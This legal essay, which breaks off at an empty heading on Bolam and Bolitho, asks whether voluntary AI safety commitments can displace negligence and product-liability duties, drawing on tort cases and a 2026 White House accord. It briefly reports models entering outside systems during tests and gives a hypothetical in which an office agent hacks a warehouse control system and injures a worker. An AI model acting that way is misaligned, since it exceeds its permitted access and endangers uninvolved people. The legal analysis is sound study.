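# Can Voluntary Industry Safety Standards Displace Binding Legal Duties for AI Developers?

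## Voluntary standards, legal duties and what it would mean to displace them

Companies that build advanced AI systems work under two sorts of safety rules, voluntary standards and binding legal duties. No law requires a company to adopt a voluntary standard. It may write its own, sign one that a government has brokered, or follow one from a standards organisation. Binding legal duties come from legislatures, regulators, courts and the company's own contracts, and a company that breaches one may have to pay a penalty or compensation. A voluntary standard displaces a legal duty when a company that follows the standard owes nothing more. Standards rarely displace duties in full, but they affect them in several weaker ways, and their legal effect differs between the United States, the European Union and England.

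One recent voluntary standard is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

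Each company undertakes to build four layers of controls and audits. The first is a set of internal controls, under which the company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these groups and oversees the fixes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the words about hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had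 reached outside systems during tests.

The four layers do not specify a level of risk at which a company must stop, qualifications for the auditor, or a consequence for a company that does less than it promised. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also promised to name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

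On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, and they agreed that each would set up its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, noted that a company that misses a date still faces no penalty.

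People close to the accord disagree about how much it settles. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harm would take "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

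"Morally binding" is not a legal category. A court enforces a promise only if it passes some legal test, and it is generally not enough that the signers feel honour-bound to keep it. But a document with no legal force of its own can still matter a good deal in a lawsuit, and the rest of the subject depends on how.

### Four kinds of voluntary standard

Sorting these standards by author helps because a judge will want to know who wrote a rule, who can change it and how definite it is.

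Developers write some of them alone. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which first appeared in September 2023, is an early example. Its first version borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories: as a model became capable of more dangerous things, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and needed nobody else's consent to do so. (Frameworks are not wholly voluntary any more. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has obliged the largest developers to publish one and keep to it. How much risk the framework tolerates is still largely the developer's choice.)

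Governments broker a second kind, such as the Joint Commitment. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model), and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI to address large social problems. The companies presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

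Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, which weakens the promise, but the four layers of the Joint Commitment include no comparable promise to stop. The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security also share no limit on risk. They agreed on 9 November 2026 to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

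Consensus standards come from committees of experts and national standards bodies. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier can then confirm that it does these things. The standard contains no test that a model must pass, so a certificate is good evidence about an organisation's procedures and rather indirect evidence about the safety of any particular model. (The industry is also planning a common standards body of its own.)

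The last kind is government guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups AI risk management under four headings, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and lists outcomes under each. A company may use all, some or none of it. A court may give the framework more weight than a company's own policy because a public body wrote it, but it is no more binding than that policy.

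### Where binding duties come from

Lawyers usually trace a binding duty to a statute, a regulation, a contract or the law of tort.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and a company must obey it whether or not it has promised to. Duball described a class action that OpenAI already faces over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs are suing under a California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and argue that the models' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under power given to it by a statute. (In the European Union, a "regulation" is a law, such as the AI Act, that binds directly in every member state.) A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, though usually only for the people who made it or whom they meant to benefit. A developer's terms of service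 may therefore settle many questions between the developer and its customers without changing anyone else's rights.

Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on any agreement. It matters most to third parties, meaning people harmed by an AI system who neither used it nor had an agreement with its developer. AI developers know that this law is unsettled. In the prospectus for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report cited by Duball.

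The most general tort is negligence. The injured person, whom lawyers call the claimant or plaintiff, has to prove four things.

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a legal obligation to take reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
3. Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The second half is often the harder one if somebody else, such as a criminal user, acted in between.
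4. Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify. Purely financial loss often does not, and that is a real obstacle for victims of an AI system that disrupts businesses without hurting anyone.

The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known approach to breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. A defendant who omits the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*. Judges and juries rarely have the numbers, so the formula serves more as an explanation of reasonable care than as a calculation. It has no term for industry practice. Such practice can help a court estimate the three quantities, for instance by showing that a precaution is more burdensome than it looks, but on Hand's approach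 it cannot settle the comparison by itself.

### The duty and the standard of care

People often confuse the first two elements when they argue about voluntary standards. The duty of care is a developer's obligation to take care toward a particular person, and the standard of care is the level of care that the duty requires. In the United States, a judge normally decides whether the developer owed that person a duty, and a jury then decides whether the developer fell short of the standard.

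American courts commonly start from a general duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, then make exceptions. English judges start from the decided cases. Where no earlier case covers the relationship between the parties, they extend the law cautiously and by analogy, an approach the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). In both systems, whether a duty exists depends on factors such as the foreseeable danger and the relationship between the parties. An industry's list of good practices has little bearing on that question, because it mostly describes what a careful developer does, which is relevant to the standard of care. Proof that a company followed every item on the list therefore usually helps a court decide whether the company breached a duty, not whether it owed one.

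### Four effects a private rule can have

A private rule can bear on a legal duty with four different strengths. From strongest to weakest:

1. It may replace the duty. Whoever follows the rule owes nothing more, and only this effect is displacement in the full sense.
2. It may supply the duty's content. The duty survives, but a court measures the defendant's conduct against the private rule instead of working out reasonable care for itself.
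3. It may create a presumption of compliance. The court starts from the conclusion that a defendant who followed the rule met the duty, and the other side can overturn that conclusion with evidence.
4. It may serve as evidence. The judge or jury learns what the rule was and whether the defendant followed it, and gives that as much weight as it seems to deserve.

A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. A developer sells an AI agent that does office work. The developer has published a safety framework, signed every available voluntary commitment and obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its outside auditor has found no problems. A customer asks the agent to resolve a late delivery. The agent breaks into the control system of a refrigerated warehouse and shuts down a pump, causing an ammonia leak that injures a woman who works there. She has never used the agent and has no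 contract with the developer or the customer.

The industry's rules cover tests for unauthorised access before release, but not limits on what an agent can reach afterwards. The developer's engineers had proposed blocking connections to industrial equipment, which would have cost $200,000 a year, but managers turned this down because no rule required it. Suppose the block would have prevented an accident that had a 2% chance of happening each year and would have cost $30 million. The expected loss without the block was then $600,000 a year, three times what the block would have cost, so the developer was negligent under Hand's test.

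If the industry's rules replace the duty, that calculation no longer matters. Once the developer shows that it followed the rules, the case against it ends. The developer owes the worker nothing, even if the block was cheap, though she may have a claim against the customer or the warehouse's owner.

If the rules only supply the duty's content, the developer will probably argue that it still wins because it followed all of them. The worker can answer that the rules deal with tests before release, while her complaint is about access after it. A court could decide that the rules fix the content of the duty only on the matters they cover and apply ordinary reasonable care to the rest, in which case she could win. The first two effects therefore differ most on matters the private rules don't cover, and there are likely to be many of these because the technology changes so quickly.

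The effect of a presumption of compliance depends on what can overturn it. The worker already has to prove breach, so a court that begins by assuming the developer was careful does not obviously make her position much worse. The presumption matters more when the law also limits how she can rebut it, for instance by demanding unusually strong proof or by accepting only proof that the developer did not really follow the rules. The engineers' proposal and its price might be enough to overturn a loose presumption, but she could lose with the same documents under a strict one, a result close to full replacement of the legal duty.

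When the rules are only evidence, following them helps the developer but does not guarantee that it avoids liability. The jury hears about the certificate and the audit, and also about the $200,000 block. It may think that a company which did so much was careful enough, or that the whole industry had overlooked a cheap and obvious precaution. The worker still has to prove the other elements of the claim, and the developer will argue that the customer's instructions or the warehouse's poor security were the real cause.

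A voluntary standard starts at this last and weakest level. It can rise above it only through a legislature that writes it into a defence, a court that adopts it as the measure of care or, in some settings, the consent of the person who was hurt. The Joint Commitment has had none of these so far. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino pointed out, and nothing in its four layers limits an injured person's claim. It can also be used as evidence against the companies that signed it. They wrote that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", and if one of them releases a model without the audit and the model injures somebody, that person's lawyer can read the sentence to the jury.

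## How courts weigh industry practice in negligence and product cases

When a voluntary standard is only evidence in a lawsuit, its value to a developer depends on how much weight the judge or jury gives it. American lawyers usually begin analyzing that question with a 1932 decision about two tugboats with broken radios.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on that part of the coast. By noon the next day they were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked and sank after its pumps failed. The crews of both barges got off safely.

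The owners of the coal and the barges argued that the tugs should have sheltered behind the breakwater, as four other tugs had done. A government station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and the masters of three of those four tugs testified that radio reports had helped persuade them to take shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets belonged to the masters personally (one was home-made) and neither worked properly. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

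No statute required a tug to carry a radio receiver, so the court in *The T.J. Hooper* had to decide whether a careful owner would have supplied a working one anyway. At trial, Coxe (1931) relied on what other tugs did. One master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". On that view, the owner was at fault because it had not kept up with common practice in its trade.

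On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) read the evidence differently from the trial court. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest relied on whatever radios their crews brought aboard. The owner could therefore argue from custom that it was as careful as its rivals, since most of them did not supply radios either.

Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, and that courts, including his own, had sometimes treated general practice as the measure of care. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that it "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". Courts decide which precautions are so plainly necessary that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else omits them too.

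Hand then reasoned that an adequate radio set was cheap and reasonably reliable if maintained. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre in a storm, and its master had no other way to get the forecasts. Hand held the tugs liable, but their owner had to pay only half the value of the barges because they had been unfit for the voyage.

People who cite the case often omit that Hand found "no custom at all" about receiving sets, since some tugs had them and some did not. That made his decision easier, because he could agree with the owners who had thought the device necessary and call the others "too slack". His remarks about a precaution that a whole industry neglects therefore went further than the case required, though later courts have adopted them. AI developers may have more to fear from the narrower reasoning, because their safeguards differ a good deal. A claimant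 who can point to one developer with a better safeguard doesn't have to persuade a jury that the entire industry was wrong.

### What custom can prove

New York's highest court considered the use of custom against a defendant in a case brought by Vincent Trimarco, who was severely cut in July 1976 when the glass door of his bathtub shattered as he slid it open. The door was made of ordinary glass that looked like safety glass. An expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlords' own manager agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who installed or replaced shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, but an intermediate court dismissed his claim because nobody had warned the landlords about the door.

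In *Trimarco v. Klein*, Fuchsberg (1982) held that the evidence was enough to support the verdict. A custom reflects the judgment and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the business a chance to learn of the safer method. It need not be universal, as long as it is fairly well defined and belongs to the same line of business.

Even so, proof of a custom did not settle the case. "Customs and usages run the gamut of merit like everything else", Fuchsberg wrote, so a jury must decide whether a custom is reasonable before holding anyone to it. He took the point from Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written in 1903 that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it.

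Trimarco still had to face a second trial on liability. The first judge had let the jury see a New York statute, in force since July 1973, which required safety glass in new bathroom installations but did not cover Trimarco's older door. The judge had told the jurors to treat the statute as one item of evidence among many, but Fuchsberg thought it had still prejudiced the landlords. Developers will probably raise the same objection when a claimant wants to show a jury an AI law that took effect after the model's release, or one from another country.

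### Putting numbers on reasonable care

If custom doesn't fix the standard of care, a court needs some other way to find it. The best-known is Hand's test, which comes from another barge case. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour while her attendant was ashore, and sank with a cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) weighed the burden of keeping someone aboard (*B*) against the expected loss (*PL*) and concluded that the owner should have had an attendant there during working hours.

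Precautions seldom remove a risk altogether, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. If *P*₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and *P*₁ the probability with it, a defendant who leaves it out is negligent when

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard before releasing a model, and the safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.1%. That would reduce other people's expected loss by $4 million, so leaving it out is negligent on this test even if no competitor uses it. A second $2 million safeguard that cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would reduce the expected loss by only $500,000. Reasonable care does not require it, because it costs more than the expected loss it would prevent.

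Evidence about competitors can still change the result by changing the estimates. Perhaps nobody uses the first safeguard because it also blocks a lot of legitimate work, which brings its true cost closer to $5 million. Or perhaps other companies tested it and found that it reduces the chance of harm only from 0.5% to 0.4%, which makes it worth $1 million. Either fact would clear the developer. At a cost of $2 million, the verdict depends on whether the reduction is more or less than 0.2 percentage points, and experts would probably not agree on such a precise figure.

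The estimates are especially uncertain for AI because there is no long record of billion-dollar accidents like the record insurers have for warehouse fires. Pre-release tests measure what a model will do in conditions the testers set up. To turn the results into a probability of injury, somebody has to guess how many people will misuse the model, how skilled they are and whether other defences will stop them. It is even harder to isolate the value of one safeguard when several overlap.

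The size of the loss is no easier to estimate. If there is a one in ten chance that the harm in the example would come to $20 billion instead of $1 billion, the average loss rises to $2.9 billion and the safeguard is worth $11.6 million. A small disagreement about the worst cases can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Scale also matters, because a dangerous error that occurs once in ten million sessions will seem remote to any one user but will occur about a hundred times in a billion sessions.

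Even *B*, the burden of a precaution in the Hand formula, is open to argument. A safeguard that delays a release may shift sales to a rival. Because that loss falls on the developer and not the public, it isn't obvious that a court should count it. Hand conceded in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that nobody can measure the formula's quantities in practice. Juries work from rougher evidence, such as what a precaution cost, who proposed it and why the company refused. Industry practice is often among the more concrete facts they have, so it carries influence that the formula alone would not give it.

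### What courts do with standards

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) reviewed 107 American decisions. They mainly found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat a failure to comply as enough by itself. To find the decisions, they searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", and for the names of standards bodies alongside terms from product cases. They then read the results and selected those that discussed standards in substance.

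The survey covers only reported decisions, so it leaves out settlements and most cases that ended in a trial court. The decisions come from many states with different laws. Hurwitz and Lu give no tally of outcomes, so "almost never" is their judgment, not a measured rate.

They also gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, asked it to find further patterns and had it draft the survey and the discussion of AI, which Hurwitz then revised. They were open about this. In one prompt they told the chatbot that its work contained at least one false citation and asked it to find an example. Some errors still made it into print. One footnote credits Hand with the phrase "collective and cumulative learning", which does not appear in his *T.J. Hooper* opinion, and another combines two cases into one. The general finding is believable mainly because it matches what Hand, Fuchsberg and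 the standard legal treatises had already said. The questions that the judges kept asking are more useful than that finding.

How courts weigh an industry standard depends largely on what a party uses it to prove. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a maritime case, the court accepted an electrical code and the company's internal rules as evidence about due care but did not treat them as binding. A party may also use a standard to show that a safer design was feasible, that the defendant knew of a danger, or that an advertisement was misleading. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, the court let experts testify that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it. A developer that advertises an outside audit could face a similar argument if the audit was less thorough than the advertisement implied.

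Courts also look at who wrote the standard and how. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* the judge thought the International Organization for Standardization's drafting process made its standards more trustworthy. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* the court heard doubts about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard represented a cross-section of interests, and the label "consensus" did not resolve them. Claimants would probably raise the same doubts about an AI standards body if the companies it was meant to restrain had filled its committees.

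A standard may be sound but written for someone other than the party it is used against. This problem often arises with rules from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which mostly tell employers how to protect their workers. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* the court found them irrelevant and misleading in a claim against a manufacturer, though other courts have admitted them where they dealt with a product's safety features. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works* the court excluded a standard on the use of hammers because jurors might have thought it legally bound the man using the hammer.

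This dispute could easily arise in the AI supply chain, where one company trains the model, a second builds an application on it and a third uses the application. If the agent in the ammonia example had followed instructions from an office customer, the developer would look for a standard that assigned customers the task of limiting what their agents could access, and the injured worker would look for one that assigned it to developers.

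A standard's date matters for similar reasons. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a more stable lift design had been feasible. By the same reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026 is poor evidence of what careful developers were doing that spring, but it may be decent evidence that they could have hired an outside auditor then, if everything an audit required already existed.

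Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties dispute what the jury may hear. An American federal judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before allowing the expert's opinion, and standards are a convenient test. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* the judge rejected an expert's reliance on OSHA rules but accepted his analysis under an engineering society's standard. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* the judge excluded an opinion on warnings because the expert had mentioned a standard without applying it. An AI standard may therefore have much of its effect before the trial begins, by giving one side's expert a recognised method and leaving the other's with only a personal opinion.

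### Breaking a standard and meeting one

A defendant usually loses more by breaking a standard than it gains by meeting one. This is clearest when the standard is a law. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute is itself a breach of the duty of care if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. New York's highest court applied the doctrine in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) to a man who drove at night without lights. The other side still has to prove causation, and a court may accept an excuse. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the same court excused two people for walking on the wrong side of a highway because the correct side was more dangerous.

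Obeying the statute does not have the opposite effect. Legislators usually set a minimum, and a reasonable person may have to do more when the circumstances are unusually dangerous. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent. (Some statutes do make compliance a defence, and federal law sometimes blocks the claim altogether, but a legislature has to provide for that.)

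Violating a voluntary standard is not negligence per se, because nobody with legal authority has required compliance. The violation is only evidence of negligence, though it can be powerful evidence because it suggests that other people thought the precaution necessary and found it practical. Proof that the defendant met the standard shows that it did what others do, but the jury may still think that the others did too little, or that the standard had nothing to do with the accident. In the ammonia example, the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its management procedures, but the worker's complaint is that the developer's agent could reach a refrigeration pump.

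Complying with industry standards protects a defendant more against punitive damages than against having to pay compensation. Courts can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's safety. Hurwitz and Lu found that judges generally refuse them where the defendant had followed the relevant standards. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment*, for example, the judge threw out a punitive damages claim over a forklift that met industry and OSHA standards. A developer that follows the industry's rules may therefore still owe compensation but have a good chance of avoiding punitive damages.

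This asymmetry also affects what companies are willing to write down. Claimants can use an ambitious internal rule against a company that falls short of it, so companies have a reason to prefer vague rules, which are hard to break. This is a reason to be a little suspicious of voluntary standards without thresholds, although lawyers' caution isn't the only possible explanation for them.

### Claims about a defective product

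People hurt by a product can often sue its maker without proving negligence. American law recognises defects in manufacture (the item departs from its intended design), design and warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, courts may weigh its risks against its usefulness, ask what an ordinary consumer would expect, or look for a reasonable alternative design. In principle, they are judging the product, not how careful the maker was. Courts disagree about whether evidence of industry standards is relevant to that judgment.

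Pennsylvania takes the strict view. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a case about a scaffold, the state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of evidence that the design met industry standards. As Hurwitz and Lu explain the decision, such evidence shows nothing about the product's characteristics and draws the jury's attention to the maker's conduct and a standards organisation's opinion. This lets a negligence defence into a claim that does not depend on negligence.

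California admits evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), which concerned a pickup truck without electronic stability control as standard equipment, the state's Supreme Court held that a jury may hear such evidence where it bears on the cost and feasibility of a safer design. The manufacturer may not use it to argue that it cannot be liable because it took as much care as its competitors. Jurors may find the two uses hard to separate, since both rest on the fact that competitors didn't fit the device either.

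If the injured warehouse worker sued over a defective design, a Pennsylvania jury would probably never hear about the developer's certificate. A California jury might hear that no rival blocked its agents from industrial equipment, but only as evidence of what a block would cost and whether it would work. She could lose in either state, but the developer could not win in either merely by proving that it had followed the industry's rules.

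Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Developers can argue that a system that runs on their own computers and changes every few weeks is a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge allowed key claims to proceed in May 2025 and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point. Settlements like this may keep the law uncertain for years.

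### Negligence and foundation models

Voluntary standards matter in negligence cases because negligence depends on how careful the defendant was. They would matter much less under strict liability, which makes defendants pay for harm they cause however careful they were. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for claims about foundation models, the general-purpose models at the core of current AI systems. He notes that earlier scholars mostly preferred other kinds of liability, often with narrower systems such as self-driving cars in mind.

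He argues partly that negligence suits AI development better than product law does. The same foundation model can write software, give advice and act as an agent. Its developer can also endanger people without selling anything, for example by storing the model's weights insecurely or by using the model inside the company. Product law handles such cases badly because it focuses on goods and consumers, whereas negligence applies to risky conduct in general.

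Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence takes better account than strict liability of benefits that go to the public rather than the developer. Suppose that releasing a model would bring $10 million in benefits, including $2 million for the developer, and that $3 million of expected harm would remain after every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability the developer would lose $1 million on the release and might cancel it, although society would have been $7 million better off. Under negligence the developer could go ahead. The weakness of this approach is that the victims would bear the $3 million themselves. Supporters of strict liability think that a company that profits from a dangerous activity should pay for its accidents, especially catastrophic ones.

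He qualifies this defence and proposes two changes that would help claimants. He would have courts recognise a duty of care for economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. He would also let a claimant reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect. The agent that broke into the warehouse's control system would seem to meet this test, so the injured worker could reach a jury without the engineers' memo about the $200,000 block. The developer could then offer its certificate and audit in its defence.

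But Ramakrishnan thinks no version of tort law is enough on its own. Society relies heavily on developers to find poorly understood risks, yet fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate those risks or tell anyone what they find. The engineers' memo, for example, is both an attempt at safety and the best evidence against the company. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

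Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence can adapt so easily. He writes about people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors and financial advisers, not about developers. These tools are valuable because they find patterns that humans cannot, so even a careful user may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a mistaken one. If no reasonable doctor could have spotted the error, the doctor was not negligent and the patient gets no compensation. Selbst adds that people are poor at supervising machines, that software exposes decisions to its security flaws, and that statistical tools may spread injuries unevenly between groups.

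Courts normally adapt to a new technology as they become familiar with it. Selbst fears that secrecy, rapid change and the differences between settings will prevent this with AI, and he suggests laws that require AI to be interpretable and transparent. Part of his worry applies to developers, who also cannot predict everything their models will do, but it is weaker for them because they can test a model and withhold it. Some harms have also become easier to foresee. After Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests, a developer could hardly call such a break-in unforeseeable. Voluntary standards that name a danger also make it harder to call that danger unforeseeable, and claimants will cite them for this purpose.

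### Whether judges know enough to overrule an industry

Developers can reasonably object to letting a judge who has never trained a model, and jurors who may know even less, decide that every company in the field was careless. Judges and jurors also decide after an accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand, and they see only the release that went wrong.

Still, Hand could decide the case without knowing how to build a radio. Witnesses from the trade told him what a radio cost, whether it worked and what a captain would have done with the forecast. Many AI cases will require about as little technical knowledge. A jury can decide whether a company should have blocked an AI agent from industrial machinery without deciding how to train one. If the company's own engineers had proposed the block, the jury is choosing between two opinions from inside the industry.

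The complaint also depends on the industry knowing how much care is enough. Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom deserves respect largely because it reflects experience, and people have had little time to gain experience with a new technology. In frontier AI, the "custom" may be the habits of half a dozen companies racing to release their models. Those companies have some commercial reason to avoid hurting their customers, who can leave, but less reason to spend money on the safety of a warehouse worker who has never bought anything from them. Their usual practice is therefore a poor guide to what they owe her.

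A shortage of independent experts can also favour the developer. The claimant has to prove negligence, but many of the people who could explain a frontier model's safeguards work for the companies that build them. A claimant who cannot find a qualified witness or obtain the test records may never reach a jury.

A developer that can show why the industry rejected a precaution, using test results and cost figures from the time, should have a much stronger defence than one that can show only that nobody took it. American courts defer more to doctors, generally accepting the profession's customary practice as the standard of care, but doctors, unlike AI engineers, need a licence and answer to disciplinary boards.

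## Where professional or industry practice does set the standard of care

Medicine is the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* that an industry cannot set its own standard of care. In a malpractice case under the traditional American rule, the jury decides only whether the doctor departed from customary practice, not whether that practice was adequate. Expert witnesses, usually doctors themselves, tell the jury what the customary practice is. The doctor still owes the patient a duty of care, but the profession's customs determine what that duty requires.

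### How medical custom became conclusive

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that American judges gave doctors this privilege for practical reasons rather than out of respect. Courts developed the rule when medicine had little prestige and its practitioners were feuding. Some patients die even under competent care, and a jury that sees only one of them can easily blame the doctor. Judges also had no scientific way to decide which of the feuding schools was right. By asking whether the doctor had followed accepted methods, they could punish incompetence without having to judge medicine as a whole.

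*A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) quotes a traditional formula that covers methods "generally recognized and accepted" in the doctor's own branch of medicine. A doctor may therefore follow a minority school that most colleagues dislike, if it is respectable enough. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required the support of a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals. Doctors also lack a defence that many businesses have, because they cannot ask patients to sign away malpractice claims.

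Medical custom can reflect doctors' efforts to avoid liability as well as what works for patients. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first thought them more of a toy than a tool. Hurwitz and Lu recount that courts began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897, and that surgeons were soon told to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. Experts later described this practice to juries as accepted medicine, though it had begun partly as a response to lawsuits.

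The best-known American decision to reject a medical custom is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959. In 1968, when she was 32, one of them first measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that young has the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless and the loss of sight was permanent.

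That reasoning is more open to dispute than the judges' confidence suggests. If a test cost $10, finding one case among younger patients would cost $250,000, not counting the cost of false alarms. Saving somebody's sight might well be worth that much, but the ophthalmologists' cut-off at 40 was not obviously foolish. Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the professional standard, and few courts elsewhere followed the decision.

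Many states have nevertheless moved in the same direction, more quietly. Choi cites Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that the custom-based standard was gradually giving way to ordinary reasonable care. The medical part of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* now supports that shift. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises American case law and tries to improve it, and its members approved the malpractice text in May 2024. The text requires a doctor to show the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", according to the definition reproduced in Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*, part of a health-law casebook, explains that custom informs this standard but does not determine it.

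The change may be smaller than it sounds, because juries would still look to what doctors think when deciding what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers." The restatement also has no force until a state adopts it. Still, anyone who models AI law on medical malpractice would be borrowing a rule that American lawyers are moving away from.

### Bolam and Bolitho

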